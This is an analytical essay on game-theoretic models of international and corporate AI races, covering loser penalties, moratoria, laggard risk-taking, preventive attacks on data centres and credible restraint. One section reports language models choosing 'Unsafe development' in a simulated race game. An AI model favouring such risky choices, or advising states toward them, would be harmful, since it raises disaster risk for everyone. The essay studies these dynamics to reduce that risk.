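The penalty has less influence while AGI is still far off. In a version with many rounds, the countries stick to one policy and earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With a B of −100 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, caution is stable if it earns at least 2.2 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution has to earn at least 20 more per round.

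### What if both sides can stop?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, somebody always builds AGI, so caution doesn't protect a country from defeat. In the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody builds it if both sides pause. A country that breaks the pause races alone and cannot lose, so its temptation to do so depends only on the prize and the disaster, not on the harm from losing. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a risk of disaster above 10 per cent removes the temptation.

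The more harm a country would suffer from losing the race, the surer it needs to be that its rival is keeping to a pause. Suppose winning is worth 10, a disaster is worth −90 to both countries, and whichever AI comes first has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. A country that breaks a pause its rival is keeping ends up 10 worse off on average. But if the rival is secretly building, joining in gives the country an even chance of winning. On average, that leaves it better off than continuing to pause by 4 if losing does no harm, 8 if the harm is 10 and 20 if the harm is 40. The country should therefore keep pausing only if it is at least 29, 44 or 67 per cent sure, respectively, that its rival is pausing too. A penalty for losing doesn't make it worthwhile to break a pause that the rival is keeping, but it does make inspections more important.

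### The suicide region

The risk of disaster stops deterring a country from deploying AGI if it believes its rival will deploy anyway. David Tan shows this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where two countries decide whether to deploy. The first to deploy pays an investment cost and wins the prize if the AGI is safe. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment is 10, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each country loses 500 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 on average. Letting the rival deploy is worth −100, because the waiting country faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. A country therefore does better by deploying, even though it expects a loss. If each country lost 5,000 in a disaster, the two figures would be −930 and −1,000. Deploying would still be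 better by 70, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever country deploys.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5, where deploying first becomes better than coming second, to 137.5, where deploying becomes worthwhile in its own right. A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so it widens the region.

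Tan writes that the winner would liquidate the loser's sovereignty, but his equations give the loser a share of the prize that can't fall below zero. Adding a loser penalty of 50, which applies if the rival's AGI is safe, lowers the value of waiting from −100 to −140. The country would then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from having it.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AGI if the country waits. If waiting instead gives a 50 per cent chance that nobody deploys, and there is no loser penalty, the choice depends on the size of the disaster. When a disaster costs 500, waiting is worth −50 and deploying is still better at −30. When it costs 5,000, waiting is worth −500 and deploying −930, so the country should wait. A large enough disaster can therefore deter a country that thinks its rival might also hold back. Tan contrasts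 his result with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back can expect to survive.

The risk of disaster can also make countries race faster if each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 500, the country expects to lose 50 less by going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. A government that dreads a rival's victory may therefore fear the rival's carelessness as well as its power, and information about the rival's safety work could reduce the fear of carelessness without affecting the fear of power.

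### Companies in a crowded market

Companies can reach the same position without any penalty for losing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing although they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, even if they build it themselves.

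In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

If losing also meant bankruptcy, the firm would have a second reason to continue. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster is worth −300 and the risk of disaster is 30 per cent whoever wins. On average, building AGI is then worth −20 to the firm and letting a rival build it is worth −90, a gap of 70. If the firm would also lose 50 by going bankrupt when a rival built safe AGI, the gap would widen to 105. An executive who warns about AI while building it may therefore be sincere, and would have reason to support rules that slowed every company equally.

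### When does self-interest favour a moratorium?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each country's own interest. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the value of losing to a safe winner at 1 − W, where W is between 0 and 1. Both countries lose C in a disaster, and C can be much more than 1. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Pausing carries none but makes a country slower. If both countries pause, the model still has one of them win, but safely.

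One country can be ahead in this model, which separates the leader's choice from the laggard's. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy, and losing is worth 0, the lowest value that Roussel and colleagues allow. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Their formulas then give three results:

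- If C is below about 1.4, both countries race.
- If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- If C is above about 3.6, both pause.

If the countries are equal, there is also a wide range of C, from about 1.6 to 8.9, where it is stable for both to pause and also stable for both to race. Whether they pause or race then depends on trust.

A loser penalty makes a moratorium harder to reach. If losing to a safe winner were worth −1 instead of 0, the laggard in the unequal example would pause only if C were above about 8.1. Each further unit of harm from losing raises this threshold by about 4.6.

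Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people worry more about losing control of AI. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. But for a moratorium to happen, fear of disaster must far outgrow fear of losing the race. By 2026, American officials were describing a loss in much more frightening terms, and the evidence on public concern about disaster doesn't show which fear was growing faster.

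### Can defeat be worse than disaster?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) provides a simple model for comparing losing the race with a catastrophe for everyone. Competitors choose how tightly to restrain a technology, and the loosest restraints determine the risk of disaster for everyone. If there is no disaster, looser restraints improve a competitor's chance of winning. The table shows the values of winning, losing and disaster in this model and the others.

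| Model | Winning safely | Losing to a safe winner | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Abraham and colleagues | A | B, above zero | Cost c to both |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Prize minus investment | Share of the prize, at least zero | Large equal loss for both |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | Between 0 and 1 | −C |
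| Polborn | Varies by competitor | 0 | −1 |

Losing to a safe winner is never worse than a disaster in these models. Most people would probably agree with that ranking. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, after colleagues suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. But he accepted a very small risk. He said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the project went on when the calculated risk was slightly lower.

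Conquered people can survive and may regain their independence, while human extinction is permanent. But leaders who decide how fast to race may have different priorities from the people they govern. A ruler who expects to lose power and be executed after a defeat may see little personal difference between defeat and extinction. Someone who expects the winner to impose permanent, extreme suffering could even prefer extinction.

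For a company that cares only about profit, losing the race can be as bad as a catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, models two firms whose profits end permanently if a disaster occurs. If losing the race would bankrupt a firm, losing would also end its profits permanently, so its enmity is exactly 1. The firm's owners and employees, however, would presumably much rather lose their money than their lives.

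A competitor may risk disaster to avoid defeat even if it considers disaster worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Suppose winning is worth 10 and a disaster is worth −100. By the formula for nuclear crises, a government that would otherwise lose for certain should accept a risk of disaster of up to 9 per cent to win if defeat is worth 0. If defeat is worth −50, half as bad as a disaster, it should accept up to 55 per cent.

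A model that sets the loser's payoff at zero can still represent a government that suffers a penalty of 50 for losing, but it must both raise the prize and lower the cost of disaster. This is because the penalty also narrows the gap between defeat and disaster. If the prize is 10 and a disaster costs 100, adding 50 to all three payoffs gives the same game with a prize of 60, no penalty and a disaster that costs 50. Raising only the prize would leave the cost of disaster at 100 and make the government look too cautious.

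In Polborn's model, a penalty for losing can greatly increase the risk of disaster. In an example with two competitors and these values, the risk rises steadily as restraints loosen, and a technology twice as powerful wins eight times out of nine. With no penalty for losing, the safest stable outcome has a 7 per cent risk of disaster. A penalty of 50 raises this to 36 per cent, and a penalty of 100, which makes defeat as bad as disaster, raises it to 60 per cent. Even a penalty of 150 raises it only to 80 per cent, because each competitor still has an even chance of winning, which a disaster would eliminate.

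### Why these laggards rarely give up

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same abilities and payoffs, so neither is a weaker competitor who could become discouraged. Polborn lets competitors value the prize differently, but they all choose the same restraints because the most reckless one sets the level of danger. A more careful competitor can match that level and improve its own chances without adding to the risk.

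Even when a model includes a laggard, the laggard isn't necessarily discouraged from racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the same settings as before, a laggard facing a leader that pauses will race whenever C is below about 3.6, and a larger lead raises this threshold towards 4.2. In one pattern of behaviour in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always races, while the leader stops at a chosen level of danger and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The follower has little reason to slow down, since only the most advanced AI creates danger.

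The laggards in these models keep racing because the only downside for them is a greater risk of disaster. If they have little chance of winning, they also have little chance of causing the disaster themselves. In the contests that produce the discouragement effect, by contrast, effort uses up competitors' resources whether they win or lose. The race that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe is more relevant here because its competitors are unequal and a rival's victory can harm them.

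Abraham and colleagues' model treats the players as equals and racing as free. If one player is behind and racing costs money, its decision to race can depend on how bad losing would be. Suppose the leader is already accelerating, and a laggard could raise its chance of coming first from 5 to 10 per cent by doing the same. With no cost to racing, as in the original model, it always would. If accelerating costs the laggard 10, those five percentage points have to be worth more than 10. When winning is worth 100 (A) and losing is worth 40 (B), they are worth only 3, so the laggard gives up. When B is −200, they are worth 15, so it races despite a 90 per cent chance of losing.

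## Does a laggard that fears defeat take more dangerous risks?

A laggard that refuses to give up can try to catch up without outspending the leader. It can skip safety tests, deploy AI that it doesn't fully understand or attack the leader's data centres. These options may appeal most to a state that has run out of money or chips, because they require no extra effort.

### Deploying too early

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states race to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which gives the winner a strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3, it understands the technology completely and can use it safely. Until then, it chooses in each period whether to wait and learn more or to deploy a version that might cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most powerful version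 it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only a crude version that it understands poorly.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, e stands for enmity. It is between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster. If an attempt fails without causing a disaster, the race continues.

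This example uses one of Stafford and colleagues' settings, in which each state has only a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period. The leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. An attempt with the laggard's crude version has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The leader can deploy an equally capable version with a 13 per cent chance of winning and only a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

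The laggard's version is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. But if the laggard waits, the leader will probably win before the laggard learns anything new. With these numbers, the laggard in the model deploys once enmity is above about 0.8. The table gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster.

| Enmity | Laggard one level behind | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
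| 0.6 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

Proposition 2 of the draft states the pattern more generally. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with crude technology settles the race, by winning it or causing a disaster (a 14 per cent chance in the example). If the product is above a threshold, an unequal race is more dangerous than a level one. Below the threshold, the level race is more dangerous, unless the product is so low that both states wait until they have mastered the technology, in which case there is no risk. The proof assumes that the safer version carries little risk, that the riskier one carries a moderate amount, and that knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Stafford and colleagues' calculations suggest that high enmity and workable crude technology make unequal races more dangerous under many other conditions too.

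Enmity alone is not enough to make a laggard take a dangerous risk. If the crude version won only one attempt in a thousand and was still as likely to cause a disaster, the laggard in the example would hold back at any enmity below 1. A state that thought defeat was worse than disaster might still take the risk.

The most dangerous laggard is one that still has a realistic chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. A runner who is much further behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has less reason to risk getting caught. A leader facing such a laggard may also take more risks, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

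A moderate lead could thus be worse for safety than a very large lead or none. Stafford and colleagues point out that other countries could in principle reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead. They warn against applying this too generally, and think reducing enmity may work better.

Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In another of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states can hold back from deploying the most powerful available version if doing so carries a disaster risk of more than about 20 per cent. If safety research cuts that risk to just under 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the total risk rises. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because frightened states may already be deploying their riskiest versions.

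Research costs the states nothing in this model, and knowledge grows at the same rate whatever they do. A laggard that holds back is still doing research, so it hasn't given up the way a discouraged competitor does in contest theory. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if research were expensive enough, a state might deploy early just to stop paying for it. They expect this to be rare, and say it is hard to find a historical case where research became too expensive to sustain.

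### Knowing who is behind

The draft dates from 2022 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal, but Trager, one of its authors, has published a related model with Emery-Xu and Park. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) examines what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. States compete less when they discover a large gap in capability, but cut back sharply on safety when they discover a small one. Overall, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each state knows only its own, unless even a small lead makes victory very likely.

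That exception may help explain why information made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the fastest team always wins. Mistaken beliefs can be dangerous too. Trager notes that a state may put too much into speed and too little into safety if it overestimates its rival. During the Second World War, American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose own project was far from producing one.

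### Falling behind in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people take more risks when they are behind. Participants played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two companies split it if they tied.

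A company that won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a company that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of a setback if it won or tied.

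Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results did not support them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either. The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and people chose Unsafe more often in that one.

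The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one regression, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices. But when the regression left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed.

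The opponent's last move was a better predictor than position in the race. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player who had chosen Safe had roughly 80 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe. This suggests that imitation or self-defence mattered more than position. Position is also hard to study here because it partly reflects past behaviour. Players usually got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those who were behind tended to be more cautious.

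The game did not penalize losers, who missed the prize but kept what they had earned in each round. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure of losing could choose Unsafe without risking one. This might explain why players who were behind took more risks, even if fear played no part. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. A version in which the loser paid a fine and either player could cause a shared loss would be closer to the race that Stafford and colleagues describe.

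### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models.

The models also reacted differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of rounds when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. When its instructions described a company head who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe in 63 per cent of rounds when leading or tied and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because players that often chose Unsafe became leaders, rather than because leading made them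 reckless. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about equally often in every position.

These results are poor evidence about how governments would behave, and the models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. If governments came to rely on AI for strategic advice, the differences between models could matter, since some might advise a country that was behind to take much more risk than others would.

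### Gambling for resurrection

A competitor facing ruin may accept a bet that loses on average because only a lucky win can save it. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 but has assets worth only 90. If its managers play safe, the bank fails and its owners get nothing. A bet with a 10 per cent chance of raising the assets to 150 and a 90 per cent chance of reducing them to 50 loses 30 on average. But the owners would keep 50 if the bet succeeded and would be no worse off if it failed, so they gain 5 on average at the depositors' expense.

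The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea in 1994 to leaders who continue a losing war because admitting defeat would cost them their jobs. Germany's decision in January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning may be an example. German leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war, but hoped Britain would run out of food first. The United States entered the war, Britain did not run out of food, and the German monarchy fell in 1918.

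A state can face a similar choice in an AI race. Suppose winning is worth 10 and a disaster is worth −100. A laggard that takes every precaution has a 5 per cent chance of winning. Rushing would raise this to 15 per cent but add a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard should rush if defeat is worth less than −45, even though it would still probably lose. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning can gain at most five percentage points, so it should not take the same 10 per cent risk of disaster, even if rushing would rule out defeat and defeat would be as bad as a disaster.

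The bank's owners gamble because they have nothing left to lose. A state that expects to keep its territory and government after losing the race could still lose both in a disaster. The comparison therefore fits best when a government expects defeat to end its country's independence or its own rule. Like the bank's depositors, other countries could then bear much of the risk without having a say in it.

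There is some evidence that competitors take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people took more risks when their chance of winning was low. They also cite a study of professional weightlifters by Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero, who found that those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far behind took less. This fits Stafford and colleagues' conclusion that the most dangerous laggard is one that could still win, although the weightlifters were risking a failed lift rather than ruin.

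### Attacking the leader

A laggard that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this would be rational if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that people who want to race because they believe this should expect rivals who share that belief to consider an attack. They don't try to prove that superintelligence would give such an advantage.

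A nuclear-armed rival would see a superintelligence project as a threat to its ability to retaliate, and so to its survival. It would have to act before the project was finished, because threats might no longer work afterwards. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but the rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps a few small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It might hope the leader would limit its response, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, although players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war.

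Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, it could keep its progress secret, or its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning the race themselves. If rivals didn't understand superintelligence, the main reason for racing would disappear. Secrecy is unlikely because data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Rivals would expect a good chance of winning only in a close race, which would leave the leader without the buffer it wanted for safety work. Better protection against spies could also make an attack more likely, since a rival that couldn't steal the leader's work would have more reason to destroy it.

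Whether an attack makes sense depends on several uncertain estimates. Suppose a laggard puts the harm from subjugation at 50 and the harm from nuclear war at 100. It thinks an attack has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and, if it doesn't, a 50 per cent chance of ending the threat. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the laggard thinks its chance of being subjugated is otherwise above two-thirds. If subjugation would be as bad as nuclear war, the threshold falls to one-third. But if the harm from subjugation is 50 and an attack that doesn't start a nuclear war has only a 10 per cent chance of ending the threat, attacking is worse than waiting even for a laggard that is otherwise certain to be subjugated.

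*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to think these conditions would be hard to meet. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see less danger. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Even so, the paper suggests that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

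The argument about science fiction is weaker than it was. By November 2026, the American president was talking about superintelligence, and China's main Party journal had warned of an intelligence explosion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes RAND research finding that leaders who believe in powerful AI may be more likely to go to war over it, so informing them could raise the risk of war. According to a RAND abstract reposted in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could strengthen the pressure to attack, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

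In a RAND report, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The attacker would then be the leader, as the United States would have been if it had bombed China's nuclear facilities. One plausible reason is that only a state with AGI would know what the technology could do.

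The low estimate for deliberate attack doesn't cover other ways a frightened laggard could make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a weaker state losing ground might let computers help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A state that feared a disarming strike might also fire too soon in a crisis, even if the leading state's AI could not find its missiles. The crisis might start over something other than AI, such as Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

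## Can the leader make defeat less frightening?

A leader that worries about a reckless laggard could try to reduce what the laggard stands to lose. It could promise not to dominate the losers, give up the means of doing so or share what it earns. If the laggard believed the leader, the loser penalty would shrink, and the laggard would have less reason to spend heavily, skip safety tests or attack the leader.

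### What halving the penalty would do

In the running example, both sides value the prize at 10, effort costs the laggard twice what it costs the leader, and only the laggard faces a penalty. Cutting that penalty from 10 to 5 lowers the laggard's stake from 20 to 15 and its reach from 10 units to 7.5. The figures in the table come from the earlier effort formulas, with the leader's first in each pair.

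| Laggard's penalty | Average effort, all-pay auction | Laggard wins | Effort, lottery contest | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.75 and 2.81 | 37.5% | 2.45 and 1.84 | 43% |
| 30 | 2.5 and 5 | 75% | 2.22 and 4.44 | 67% |
| 15 | 4 and 5 | 60% | 2.47 and 3.09 | 56% |

When the penalty for losing falls from 10 to 5, both sides try less. In the all-pay auction, both also gain, the laggard by 5 on average and the leader by 2.5. Part of the leader's prize may be the power to dominate the laggard. If giving up that power halves the penalty, the leader still gains as long as it values the power at less than 2.5.

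Halving a penalty of 30 works less well because the laggard still has the larger reach. In the all-pay auction, the laggard then tries as hard as before, and the leader tries harder because its chances have improved. Partly reassuring a very frightened rival could therefore speed up the race.

A smaller penalty for losing can also make dangerous choices less attractive. In the earlier example, a laggard could triple its chance of winning by accepting a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Rushing made sense only if defeat was worth less than −45, so the laggard would no longer rush if the harm from defeat were cut from 60 to 30.

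The leader's promise works only if the laggard fears defeat, the promise covers the loss it fears, and it expects the leader to keep the promise after winning. If the laggard sees only a 50% chance that the leader will keep its promise, a promise to remove the whole penalty of 10 has the same effect as halving the penalty.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", which means using powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could show this restraint and still win the race and sell its AI everywhere. Patell and Guest mainly want to prevent a rival from starting a war out of fear, but they note that the same fear could make rivals develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

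They describe two problems that a decisive strategic advantage would make worse. The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to bind a much stronger country later. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and other states might no longer be able to punish that country. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may be more aggressive, or the current one may become so once domination looks easy.

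Patell and Guest give a condition for when a rival should hold back despite the type-shift problem. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled. Even if it is sure that the current American government means well, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that those intentions will change is at most 20 per cent.

A government can support a promise with a costly signal, an action whose cost makes the promise more believable. There are four kinds, which differ in when the government bears the cost.

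| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Leaving assets with a third party |

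Sunk and instalment costs do little to make the leader's promise credible. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rival has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it would accept the same costs and break its promise later.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize a government for breaking its promise, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival and lose 20 in reputation, it will promise restraint and then dominate anyway. If it would lose 100, it has no reason to dominate, and the rival doesn't need to know whether the government is aggressive or peaceful. Damage to reputation alone probably isn't a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed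 to benefit.

### Giving up the means to dominate

The leader could also make trampling impossible, an approach Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons, or AI that refuses to use them no matter who gives the order.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably refuse to design weapons. The rival would also have to check the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. An AI that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that helped people design them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Forcing every successor to keep the limits could also be dangerous, because developers may need to change an AI's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong.

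Some of Patell and Guest's other proposals are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Each side would have to trust that the other could not fool the sensors these systems rely on. Patell and Guest say it seems very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today.

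More ordinary steps include appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. No single step is likely to be enough, though several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming.

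### How sure is the rival?

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very difficult if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage alone, though it might be possible with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Reassurance is much easier if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would want to use it to trample the rival.

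Suppose a rival would attack only if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. If it is certain of American dominance, it has to be at least 80 per cent sure that the promise will hold in order to hold off. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance of American dominance, being 50 per cent sure is enough. The promise may not have to last for ever, because a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then.

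In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects less from promises, because the United States and China trust each other too little. He proposes that each side promise not to attack the other's AI programme, but he relies more on resilience, such as dispersed data centres, better cybersecurity and a protected ability to retaliate. These measures let a laggard reduce its own penalty for losing without trusting anyone. A leader that wanted to reassure the laggard could avoid threatening those defences, for example by not trying to track the laggard's nuclear submarines.

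Mazarr also cites reports that Chinese experts did not think China was approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. He wrote in February 2026, before American officials began to describe defeat as a catastrophe and before AI research accelerated that summer. If Chinese leaders still hold that view, the United States has less fear to remove, but they would also find a promise easier to believe now than after they became alarmed.

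### Sharing the gains

A leader can also make losing less damaging by sharing what it wins. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a pledge by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a company gets a payoff of 1 for building safe AI first and 0 if there is a disaster.

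Suppose two companies each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. With no clause, the leader takes precautions of 0.4, so disaster follows 60 per cent of the time. If both have pledged to donate two-thirds of the prize, and each considers a donated dollar worth three-quarters as much as one it keeps, winning safely is worth 0.83 instead of 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.5 instead of 0. The trailing company has much less to gain by cutting precautions to overtake, so the leader can take every precaution and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83, because the added safety is worth more to it than the money it gives away.

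Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, and that most would still want it after learning who was ahead. The main exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway.

The result depends on companies caring about the good causes. If a company places no value on donated money, losing is still as bad relative to winning as it was before, so the clause doesn't make the race safer. Payments to the losers themselves would work better on such companies. In Gan's model, every lab that survives keeps some value, and the commercial leader also wins a prize. His formulas imply that if the winner had to divide half the prize equally among all three labs, the most dangerous period of development would last about 29 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent.

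The same idea applies to states. Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser suffers a penalty of 10, and the two agree that whoever wins will give the loser 3. Winning is now worth 7 and losing −7, so each side's stake falls from 20 to 14. Both sides then reduce their effort by 30 per cent, and their chances of winning stay the same. A promise that protected only the laggard would improve the leader's odds. In David Tan's model of the suicide region, sharing also weakens the incentive to deploy first.

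But money is poor compensation for lost independence, and a dominant winner could stop paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with companies, where a firm that earned a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce its pledge in court.

### Would a reassured laggard slow down?

A laggard that no longer fears defeat may still want to win. In the running example, even with no penalty for losing, it still competes half the time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower keeps racing because its profits grow with its own capability. In that paper, companies also find it harder to sustain a joint slowdown the longer they can hide new models from each other.

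Sharing gains reduces this motive, but a promise not to dominate may not. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the settings used earlier, the laggard joins the leader in pausing only if a disaster would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader shared enough to make losing worth half as much as winning, that threshold would fall to about 1.3.

Removing the laggard's fear of defeat is still worthwhile if it makes the laggard less reckless. In the running example, removing a penalty of 10 cuts the laggard's average effort in the all-pay auction from 5 units to 1.25. The leader would then be more likely to stay ahead if it used some of its lead to work on safety.

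### Reassurance and pressure

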